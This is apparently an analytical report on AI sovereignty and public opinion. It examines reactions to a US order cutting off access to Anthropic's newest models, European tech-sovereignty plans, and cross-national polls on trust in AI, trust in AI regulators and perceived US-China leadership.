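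Critics abroad said Washington had a "kill switch", the ability to disable a system remotely, because it could cut foreigners off from American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions to the shutdown. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable.

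The immediate damage was probably small. Fable had been public for only three days, so hardly any hospital can have come to rely on it, and Americans lost access too. But the precedent alarmed people. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* says that, by several accounts, the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It also came without warning, and American organisations were the first to regain any access.

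The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes two earlier, smaller cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The note, published three days after the shutdown, also interprets the order behind the shutdown as an attempt to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models. That may have been one motive, but the administration gave a different reason.

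Experts met on 17 June at a workshop held by Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that the main international reaction concerned American control over the model rather than its potentially dangerous capabilities, which the incident had also highlighted. This is a problem for supporters of international governance, because when one government restricts a model for safety reasons, others may conclude only that they need a model it can't restrict.

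### Should a country try to do everything itself?

On 3 June, before the shutdown, the European Commission proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a proposed four-level test of how sovereign a cloud or AI system is, meant to ensure that no supplier can shut down sensitive public work. Nolan reports an estimated investment of €422 billion over a decade, with financing still unsettled, and says that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

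Even a generous package would fall far short of self-sufficiency, and many researchers think governments shouldn't attempt it. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) argues that no country can separate itself entirely from cross-border research networks, supply chains and data. Song and colleagues call full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible.

Besides cost, they argue that a state must trade off three things: control over its AI, access to the most capable AI, and consistency among its policies. A government that insists on home-built models gains control, but its army and hospitals work with worse tools than their counterparts abroad use. They think a country that can't use the best systems also loses sovereignty, because it becomes less able to defend itself or run its services. They therefore recommend that governments secure access to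 foreign models, keep enough computing power at home for essential services, and become indispensable to other countries in some area, such as energy or specialised data.

Like Abiri, the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel doubts that a lead in AI will last, and it recommends that Europe concentrate on getting AI into its factories. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that racing to close a gap of a few percentage points in capability might not be worth the cost.

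The French council replies that it would be risky to give up building models on the assumption that foreign ones will always be available. In January, Song and colleagues advised governments to secure access to the best foreign models. By mid-June, customers had lost two such models within hours of an order from Washington. The council adds that data centres in France might help in negotiations but would not stop the United States from switching off American services that run in them.

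This is a good objection to relying on access alone, but it doesn't justify self-sufficiency. The council complains that Europe lost a leading cybersecurity model. A European model well behind the frontier could not have replaced it, though such a model can keep ordinary work going, such as translating documents or answering routine questions from citizens.

The case for training a national model depends largely on whether open-weight models keep up with the best closed ones, which the Stanford programme treats as a central uncertainty. If they do, a country can download and adapt one, and has little need to train its own. If they fall far behind, losing access to the closed models would do much more harm, but few countries could build a substitute. Training from scratch makes most sense if companies stop publishing strong models while a country can still afford to train a respectable one.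 That is plausible, because the French council thinks opinion in Washington is already turning against open-weight models.

Countries could also pool their money. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The Stanford programme sees serious obstacles, because each country would be tempted to let others pay and Washington could offer attractive deals to individual members. Pooling also stops short of national independence, since a German who relies on a model in Canada still relies on a foreign country, though one less likely to cut off access.

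### Europeans like the idea, up to a point

Large majorities in European polls support technological sovereignty, but most of these polls are about digital technology in general. The polls below that have dates were conducted before the Fable episode, so they measure what people thought when a cut-off was still hypothetical.

The highest support comes from a Eurobarometer survey that the European Commission ran across the EU in February and March 2026, while it was promoting its sovereignty package. The European Commission (2026) reports that 85% supported investment in digital infrastructure developed in the EU and 82% favoured less dependence on suppliers outside it. Both are easy to agree with, but support was lower when interviewers mentioned a cost. In that case, 58% would switch to an EU provider even if it meant "slightly higher costs" (wording from Woman Digital's *Digital Decade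 2026*, 2026). A larger price increase would presumably put off more people.

Willingness to pay varies widely between countries. Trindade Pereira (2026), in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds*, reports 76% in Denmark, which had recently faced American threats over Greenland, and 35% in Estonia. Younger people were much more willing than older ones. Security and data protection appealed to more people than independence did. In Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), 50% said greater security and reliability would encourage them to switch, 49% said better protection of personal data, and 33% said less dependence on countries outside the EU. Some of these people would presumably be content with an American service that was secure and private.

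Europeans' support for using European technology varied with the question in two YouGov polls taken a month apart. In March 2026, YouGov asked more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland about replacing American services such as email, data storage and payments with European ones. Just over 60% thought it a good idea and 13% a bad one (Scott, 2026, *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*). In April, YouGov polled the same five countries for the Business Software Alliance, a lobby group whose members include large American software companies. This time, 60% said Europeans should be free to choose a provider from anywhere, and 25% said they should be able to choose only EU providers (BSA, 2026).

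These results are compatible, because a person can want good European services to exist without wanting the law to forbid the others. People answering the April question were also told to assume that every provider follows EU rules, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring a European one. BSA's other headline finding was that only 8% put a provider's headquarters among their top two criteria, but this concerns people's own choice of email or cloud storage. Someone who picks an email service on price may still want the army to buy from European providers.

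Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has an interest in more spending on digital technology. Bitkom (2026) surveyed 1,003 Germans aged 16 and over and found that 72% thought Germany too dependent on the United States for AI, and 67% would like to use a German AI. But among those who used AI, 71% used ChatGPT and only 4% used Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral. One likely reason is that 77% of these users had never heard of Le Chat.

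The Italian polling company SWG also asked about AI when it surveyed people in all 27 EU countries in January 2026. The survey was for a project funded by the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and run by the newspaper Corriere della Sera and Cineca, a consortium that runs supercomputers and stands to gain from public investment in them. *The urgent need for Europe* (Luna, 2026) reports that 55% called a European path in AI and cloud computing a top priority, and 59% saw an American cut-off as a real and current risk. The question about the cut-off included the phrase "unimaginable damage", which probably made the threat feel more real.

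### How much would people pay, and for what?

The communications consultancy FGS Global polled people in Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany and Italy about technological sovereignty. According to its undated report, *The Global Technology Race*, they ranked telecoms networks highest among the technologies and attached no particular importance to sovereignty in AI. This may be because people have more experience of losing a phone signal than of losing access to a chatbot they needed.

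Two in five said they would pay 50% more for technology from domestic companies, but I doubt as many would do so when actually buying it.

Respondents did not have to pay anything, and in the BSA poll 43% named price among their top two reasons for choosing a provider. FGS Global has its own interest here, since it advises companies and offers the research as a guide to where they can "shape the debate".

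Asking people about public spending tests their support for national AI more than asking whether they want independence, because the money has other uses. FGS Global found Europeans more likely than Americans or Japanese to prefer spending on frontline public services. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) reports that Europeans support new technology if it strengthens security, inclusion and social welfare.

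Japan is the only Asian country in any of these polls. Japanese respondents, like Germans and Italians, showed some support for pooling technology with allies, and were less confident than Americans that technological sovereignty was achievable. European answers are a poor guide to opinion in India, South Korea or the Gulf states, where governments have some of the most ambitious AI programmes and people have different reasons to worry about foreign technology.

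Europeans have doubts about feasibility too. In YouGov's March poll, 41% called replacing American services unrealistic and 40% called it realistic. Germans were the most pessimistic, with 51% calling it unrealistic, although only 12% thought it a bad idea. The French were more hopeful, but 89% had heard little or nothing about their government's plan, announced in January 2026, to move officials from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French service by 2027. For now, ministers who want to buy European can probably do so without much public opposition, but few voters seem likely to punish them for being slow.

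## How do publics differ in their view of AI, and which governments do they trust with it?

Japan was the only Asian country in the polls on sovereign AI. Surveys of attitudes to AI itself cover much more of Asia, and most find more enthusiasm there than in Europe or North America. Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world, even though American companies make most of the best systems. People usually trust their own government more than foreign ones to regulate AI, and their trust in a foreign government seems to follow their general opinion of that country.

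### Where people are hopeful and where they worry

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, reports that 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024. But 52% said such products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

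In November 2025, the public relations company Edelman found that 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

National attitudes to AI can change within a few years. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, slightly more than in China. In India, the share who felt nervous about it rose by 14 points in a single year, while the share who felt excited rose by two. Both can rise together because people can be excited and nervous at once.

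Answers look gloomier when Pew Research Center asks people to weigh the two feelings against each other, by choosing whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the 25 countries in Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, and the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI*. At the other end, 16% were mainly concerned in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

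Ipsos and Pew both ran these surveys in spring 2025. Their results are compatible because someone who thinks AI does more good than harm but worries about it a lot counts as an optimist in the Ipsos survey and as concerned in Pew's.

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited. The three-point rise in concern could be due entirely to a change in which countries were surveyed, but *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern did grow in some places.

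Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, about seven in ten adults or more expected AI to cost jobs over the next two decades. South Korea's result is surprising because so few Koreans had been mainly concerned about AI a year earlier. They may have changed their minds, or they may expect job losses and welcome the technology anyway.

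Gallup and Microsoft surveyed a different set of 37 countries, which Diego-Rosell (2026) describes as mostly optimistic in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because elsewhere positive feelings tend to rise with AI use. Gallup didn't yet have results for France or Germany.

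### How much does nationality matter?

The pattern across countries changes when people are asked about particular uses of AI. The International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration between research institutes, asked about three uses in 29 countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about 60% of adults worried that AI would take over many human jobs, 57% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them.

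Filipinos were the most concerned about all three. This complicates the common claim that South-East Asians are optimistic about AI, which rests on Ipsos data from Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robot surgeons.

Bautista and colleagues also calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes. The rest is variation among people in the same country. Even with a share this small, there can be large gaps between national averages.

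The calculation uses log-odds. If 60% of people are worried, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5. The usual method sets the variance within countries at π²/3, or about 3.29. If differences between countries account for 6% of the total variance, the variance between countries, *v*, satisfies *v* / (*v* + 3.29) = 0.06, so *v* is about 0.21. The standard deviation is the square root of *v*, 0.46, and measures how far a typical country is from the average. If the average is 60%, then 70% of people would be worried in a country one standard deviation above it, and 49% in a country one standard deviation below.

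The share of people worried about jobs ranges from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and is 68% in the United States. A gap that large could well affect what governments do. But a person's country is a poor guide to whether they are worried, since almost one in five Filipinos isn't and more than two in five Finns are.

### Problems in comparing countries

Online surveys may make poorer countries look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. In a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were far more urban and educated than Nigerians in general, and that separate data on whole populations show more AI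 use in richer countries. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This helps, but graduates in Lagos who join an online panel may still differ from other graduates there.

Ipsos also does most of its interviewing online, so its Indonesian figures probably describe well-connected Indonesians better than they describe farmers.

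Some apparent differences between countries may also reflect when people were surveyed. Bautista and colleagues combine national surveys conducted between late 2022 and early 2026. People who answered in the first months may never have used a chatbot, while by the end chatbots had been available for three years.

Acquiescence bias, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may also be stronger in some countries than in others. Ipsos asks separately whether AI makes people excited and whether it makes them nervous, so the bias should raise both figures. In China and Indonesia, excitement was very high but nervousness was below 50%, which suggests that the bias explains only part of their enthusiasm.

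Even within one country, similar questions can give quite different results. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. This 13-point gap is as large as many reported gaps between countries. By February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of 5,119 US adults told Pew that they distrusted the government to regulate AI, up from 47% in the 2025 survey. The rise in distrust could reflect a change in opinion, an effect of wording, or both.

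### What could explain the differences?

Researchers and commentators offer five main explanations for why publics differ in their view of AI: hopes of prosperity, trust in government, experience of using AI, national pride, and caution among survey respondents in China. Trust in government and experience of using AI have the most evidence, but all of it is correlational.

In line with the broad pattern, people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more positive than most about what AI would do for their own jobs and for the job market. In the United States 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% across all the countries Ipsos surveyed. These answers are weak evidence that people in fast-growing economies see new technology as a way to get richer, because expecting AI to improve your job is part of being optimistic about AI. A fairer test would compare optimism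 about AI with something measured separately, such as how fast incomes had risen over the previous decade.

A country's income seems to matter, since Pew found that concern is more widespread in rich countries. But Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and also one of the most hopeful about AI.

People in rich countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links their fear of job losses to this awareness. Within countries, however, Axios reports that men and highly educated people are more likely both to know about AI and to be excited about it. A pattern between countries may not hold between the people who live in them, and campaigners who hope to change minds by informing people could be misled by either pattern.

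People who expect officials to deal with the harms of AI have less reason to fear it. Ipsos found that trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly is generally higher in countries where people are more excited about AI. Trust is highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%), and lowest in the United States. The comparison doesn't include China.

Higher trust in government does not always go with less concern about AI. In both Australia and South Korea, 46% of people trusted their government to regulate AI, yet about half of Australians and only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about it. Just 32% of Japanese people trusted their government to regulate AI, but they were still relatively relaxed about robot surgeons. Trust in government may reduce worry, but something else must explain the difference between Australia and South Korea.

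There is strong evidence that individuals' views of AI vary with their experience of using it. Gallup found that frequent users trusted AI more and worried about it less. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that nobody knows which way the relationship runs. Using AI might make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable with it might use it more. The survey's question about trust asked only whether AI gives accurate information, so a person could say they trust AI and still expect it to put many people out of work.

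Americans have become more worried about AI as chatbots have spread. About half of American adults now use chatbots. SSRS, a polling company, reports that 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI in Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were mainly excited. Pew also found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Using AI could still reassure people a little, if bad news about jobs and safety has worried them more.

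National pride is harder to test, because none of these surveys measures pride in a country's AI. It doesn't seem to be the main cause of enthusiasm, since Americans are lukewarm about AI while Indonesians are among the happiest with it, even though Indonesia depends heavily on foreign models. Pride may add something in China, where the government presents AI as a national project, but it can't explain the enthusiasm in countries that import most of their AI.

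People in China might also hide their doubts, especially about something their leaders have made a national priority. Pollsters can check for this with a list experiment. They give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry about how the government uses AI". Each person says only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to reveal their answer to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of people hold the sensitive view. The gap between this figure and the share who admit the view when asked directly shows how many people hide it.

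Without such a test, the best evidence comes from questions that carry little political risk. Ipsos asked one such question, whether AI would reduce the time it takes people to get things done, and 78% in China said yes, compared with 56% across all countries. People in Indonesia, which has competitive elections, are similarly excited about AI. Caution may therefore inflate the Chinese figures, perhaps by a lot on questions about the government, but it probably did not create the enthusiasm.

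### Which governments do people trust to regulate AI?

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. People tended to trust their own country most and China least. In 2026 Pew repeated the questions about the EU, the United States and China in far fewer places. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) reports that there were 12, and The News International gives medians for the seven middle-income countries among them.

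| Regulator | Trust it, 25 countries (2025) | Don't trust it, 25 countries (2025) | Trust it, seven middle-income countries (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 35% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The 2025 and 2026 surveys covered different groups of countries, which may explain why trust in the EU appears to have fallen sharply and China appears to have moved into first place. Nine of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey were EU members. The places where China came first in 2026 were Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. A median gives every country the same weight, so changing which countries are included can reverse the ranking even if nobody's opinion changes.

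CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported in its headline only that China leads. The claim is fair for those places but wrong about world opinion. Still, the 2026 results correct the impression, which the 2025 survey could easily leave, that almost nobody trusts China with AI. Fagan suggests that China's AI rating probably benefited from a wider improvement in its image, since favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the previous year.

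The 2025 survey is consistent with this. People were more likely to trust the EU, the US or China to regulate AI if they had a favourable view of that power, or if they were excited about AI. Few respondents can have compared the EU's AI Act with China's filing rules, so most presumably relied on what they already thought of each power.

Trust in the EU to regulate AI was slightly higher in member countries (a median of 54%) than in countries outside it (48%). Germans and Dutch people were among the most trusting, while Greeks and Italians were among the least. Americans were split over their own country, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI and 47% not. Almost as many, 43%, trusted the EU.

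Americans are divided by party. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president at the time, so some of these answers may reflect opinions of him. If a Democrat wins the White House, the gap could easily reverse even if American rules stay the same.

"Effectively" is also ambiguous. Of two people who dislike China's censorship, one might say that China regulates AI effectively because its government can force companies to obey, and the other might say it doesn't because of the censorship. Trust in a country also differs from respect for its technology. Public First, a London consultancy, polled 15 countries in 2026, and clear majorities in 11 of them thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. But The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI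 race* reports that China was not the most trusted.

### What Americans and Chinese think of each other's governments

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, matter most for any international agreement, but Pew's 2025 survey didn't include China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) used parallel surveys in both countries to measure how far people trusted various organisations involved in governing AI. Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between.

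Americans may only slightly prefer their own government on AI. Pew found the United States only one point ahead of the EU among Americans, which is effectively a tie. Ipsos found that Americans trust their government less on AI than people in any other country it surveyed trust theirs. The two findings are consistent, because a government can rank first even when every score is low.

In China, nervous respondents could distort both ends of the ranking by exaggerating their trust in Beijing and their distrust of Washington, since both are safe answers. Americans face no such pressure and gave the same order, so caution can't be the whole explanation. But it could make the gap in trust between the two governments look wider in China than it is.

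Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society, and people who supported international cooperation, had more trust in a broad range of organisations, including the rival government. In an earlier talk on the study, Li (2025) described those who supported cooperation as having a "globalist perspective". Li concluded that messages about shared benefits and collaboration may help to narrow the gap in trust.

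Supporters of cooperation may see a rival country differently, but higher trust in every government doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between trust in their own government and trust in the rival. Suppose one American rates their trust in Washington at 6 out of 10 and in Beijing at 2, while another, who favours cooperation, gives Washington 7 and Beijing 3. The second person trusts Beijing more, but both have a gap of four points. Some people may also give high scores to everything, including cooperation, and this habit alone would produce a similar pattern. To find out whether supporters of cooperation see the rival differently, researchers should compare the gaps as well as the scores.

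### Distrusting a rival and wanting joint rules

Li thinks low trust makes international cooperation on governing AI harder, but distrust of a rival can also be a reason to want binding rules, since people rarely demand inspections of those they trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let each side inspect the other's missile bases, although neither had much trust in the other's intentions.

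People can distrust a regulator and still support regulation, as American opinion on domestic AI rules shows. Few Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Yet in a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI. The rest weren't sure. Some of the distrust evidently comes from people who expect the government to do too little. Similarly, an American who thinks Beijing will release dangerous AI systems might want a treaty to prevent it.

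Distrust of China can also lead people to oppose a treaty, because they may expect China to cheat and the treaty to bind only the honest side. Much depends on whether they believe inspectors could catch a violation. That is a hard technical question for AI, because copying a model is much easier than hiding a missile. Two people who both distrust China can therefore want opposite policies, and researchers can't tell them apart by asking only about trust.

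Separate polls on trust and on joint rules don't show how many people distrust a country on AI but still support an international agreement. If 60% of a country's people distrust China on AI and 60% support an agreement, the share who do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It must be at least 20% because the two groups add up to 120%. To measure the overlap, pollsters need to ask the same people both questions, and preferably describe how the agreement would be enforced.

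### Does rivalry cause the distrust?

Li reads the mirrored results as a sign that geopolitical competition and loyalty to one's own group shape trust. This is reasonable, but the surveys can't show that rivalry is the cause. For Americans, China is a rival, a one-party state, a foreign country with an unfamiliar language and the subject of many unfriendly news stories. Any of these could lower trust, even without a contest over AI.

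In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 60% of people didn't trust China to regulate AI, although hardly any of those countries were competing with it for leadership in AI. If rivalry were the main reason for distrusting China, people in these countries should distrust it much less than people in competing countries do. Many of the countries were American allies, and their publics may have adopted some of the American sense of rivalry. But their distrust could just as well come from views about democracy, trade or human rights that predate the AI race.

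Causation could also run the other way, if people who distrust China are quicker to see its progress in AI as a threat and vote for politicians who promise to beat China.

A better survey would add countries that differ from China in only one important respect. Americans could rate Vietnam, for example, which is also a one-party state but is not a serious competitor in AI. If they trusted Vietnam much more than China, that would suggest rivalry was the more likely cause of their distrust of China. If they distrusted both about equally, the political system would be the more likely cause. Neither result would be conclusive, because Americans know much less about Vietnam. A stronger test would be a survey experiment that reminded some people of the competition in AI before they rated each government, to see whether the reminder lowered trust in China alone or in every foreign government.

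## Who do people think is ahead in AI, and how much do they want their country to lead?

Along with the distrust of China, there is a widespread belief that it is ahead in AI. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a study published in June 2026, and in 11 of those countries more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. It is less clear what Americans think. About half told Public First that their own country was ahead, but only 12% said the same to Pew Research Center later that month. Americans answer more consistently when asked whether they want their country to lead. Most do, but many have only a mild preference.

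### Eleven countries out of fifteen

The Public First poll covered eight advanced economies, including Japan, Germany and the United States, and seven emerging ones, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). Public First did not poll in China (Chen, 2026). The firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

China was the most common answer but fell short of half in the national figures Wilkins gives in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. In Britain, 44% said China was ahead and 26% said the United States. The figures were 49% and 36% in Mexico, and 40% and 27% in Canada, with French answers similar to Canadian ones. These figures don't support The Next Web's report of "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11 countries. "Majority" would be right only among people who named one of the two countries.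 In Britain 70% did, and 63% of those chose China.

Germans were the least likely to put the United States ahead, at 23%. More people chose the United States only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. Japan, India and Vietnam all have long-running territorial disputes with China, which may have affected people's answers there. People's trust in China to regulate AI follows their general opinion of China, and their judgement of its technology could easily do the same. But three countries are too few to be sure, and people there may just see more American products.

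The poll measured impressions, which may be wrong, since American companies still make most of the best AI systems. The Next Web suggests that people have been influenced by headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. They may also be thinking of things that model rankings leave out, such as factory robots or how quickly a country puts AI to use.

### Whose AI do people trust?

Public First found that people trusted their own country's AI models most. It ranked other countries' models by net trust, the percentage of people who trust them minus the percentage who distrust them. Chen reports that Japan came first with +22, followed by the United States with +16, while China came tenth with −8.

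Japan's first place probably reflects people's views of the country rather than of its AI models, which few people outside Japan can have used.

A net score also doesn't show how many people have an opinion. China would score −8 whether 40% of people trusted its models and 48% distrusted them, or 5% trusted them and 13% distrusted them. The Next Web reports both strong trust and strong distrust, which is closer to the first case. Views of American models are milder, with about 19% of people outside the United States saying they distrusted them. If the score of +16 covers roughly the same people, about 35% trust American models and nearly half have no clear view.

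Distrust doesn't seem to change what people use. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Americans behave similarly with Chinese products. DeepSeek's chatbot topped the American app charts in January 2025, and a third of American adults use TikTok. A government that relies on distrust of foreign models to win customers for a national one may therefore win fewer than it hopes.

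More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. This shows support for ownership, which is different from wanting their country to lead in AI. Just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named geopolitical rivalry. According to GZERO Media, their common fears included lost jobs, misuse and losing control of advanced systems. People can have these fears without caring which country is ahead.

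### 51% or 12%?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June, in which 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% weren't sure. Among Public First's American respondents, by contrast, 51% said the United States was ahead, 24% said China was and 25% said they didn't know.

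Part of the gap comes from the answers on offer. Pew let people say that the two countries were about equal. Public First apparently didn't, since its three figures add up to 100%. If everyone who answered "about equal" in Pew's survey had picked the United States instead, the American share would have risen from 12% to 30%. The share who were unsure was also 8 points higher in Pew's survey. If those 8 points had gone to the United States too, its share would have reached 38%.

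Even that very generous assumption leaves the American share 13 points short of 51%, and China at 36% when Public First found 24%. Removing a middle option gives people no reason to stop choosing China, so something else must explain why so many more people favoured the United States in one poll than in the other.

The samples may differ, as Pew uses a probability panel. If Public First used volunteers from online panels, as consultancies often do, it may have reached too many people who are keen on technology. But Pew's breakdown by group suggests that this would make little difference. In its survey, 16% of chatbot users, 17% of Republicans and 18% of men thought the United States was ahead, all far below 51%.

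Careless respondents could account for a few more points. People who click through a survey for a reward may favour whichever answer comes first. Pew Research Center (2026) randomised the order of the two countries to cancel out this effect. If Public First always listed the United States first, careless clicking would have raised the US share.

The wording could matter more. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI, while Public First's question, as Chen describes it, was about capability and innovation. Americans may associate "innovation" with Silicon Valley and "advanced" with Chinese robots. Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Pew asked about the two countries near the end, after asking whether AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. 51% of respondents had said it would, so some may have been feeling pessimistic by then.

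News events are a weaker explanation. Public First's results were out by 16 June, so its interviews probably took place before the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models on 12 June. All of Pew's interviews took place during the suspension. Americans who followed the story might have thought less of their AI industry because its best models were switched off, or more of it because its models were capable enough to worry the government. Either reaction seems unlikely to move opinion by 39 points.

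Two surveys from 2025 help show which result is unusual. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his government commission on AI finished its work. For its *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), the Reagan Foundation, which favours a strong military, asked 2,507 US adults about defence in October and November, though it put most questions to only half of them.

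| Survey of Americans | Most favourable answer | Middle answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup 2025, from Vigers and Lall | US is moving ahead of other countries: 12% | Keeping pace: 34% | Falling behind: 22%; unsure: 32% |
| Reagan Foundation, late 2025 | US is the best in the world at AI: 24% | One of the best: 52% | Anything else: 24% |
| Public First, published June 2026, from Wilkins | US is ahead: 51% | Apparently none | China is ahead: 24%; don't know: 25% |
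| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US is more advanced than China: 12% | About equal: 18% | China is more advanced: 36%; unsure: 33% |

These questions measure different things, because a country can be one of the best in the world and still be behind China, or be ahead of everyone and losing ground. But whenever pollsters offered a moderate answer, no more than a quarter of Americans chose the most favourable one. Few Americans seem convinced that their country is clearly ahead, though many will say it is ahead when the only other options are China and "don't know".

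The difference in the share choosing China, 36% against 24%, is still unexplained. A pollster could investigate it fairly cheaply by giving each version of the question to a random half of the same panel. Until somebody does, neither 12% nor 51% is safe to quote as the share of Americans who think their country leads.

### The comparison with the space race

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). In 1965, nearly half thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. Semafor takes the difference as a sign that Americans were more optimistic then.

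They may well have been, but the two questions are too different to show it. The 1965 question was about the present and a single rival, while the 2025 question was about every other country and a date ten years away. Someone who thought the United States was well ahead in 2025 could still hesitate to answer yes.

The closest modern equivalent of the 1965 question is whether the United States is ahead of China now. Americans are about as confident as they were in 1965 if we use Public First's figure of 51%, but far less confident if we use Pew's 12%. The comparison therefore depends on the same unresolved issue of wording.

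People in 1965 also had clearer evidence to judge by. A Soviet cosmonaut made the first spacewalk that March, an American followed in June, and anyone who read a newspaper could follow each country's progress. AI has no comparable events that everyone understands, which may be why a third of Americans couldn't tell Pew who was ahead.

Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project again in June 2026. The summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), deals mainly with use, trust and training. It gives no new figure on American leadership, so there is no trend to report yet.

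### Most Americans want to lead, many of them mildly

In spring 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) called this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view that the country must win in AI. A year later, Pew found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

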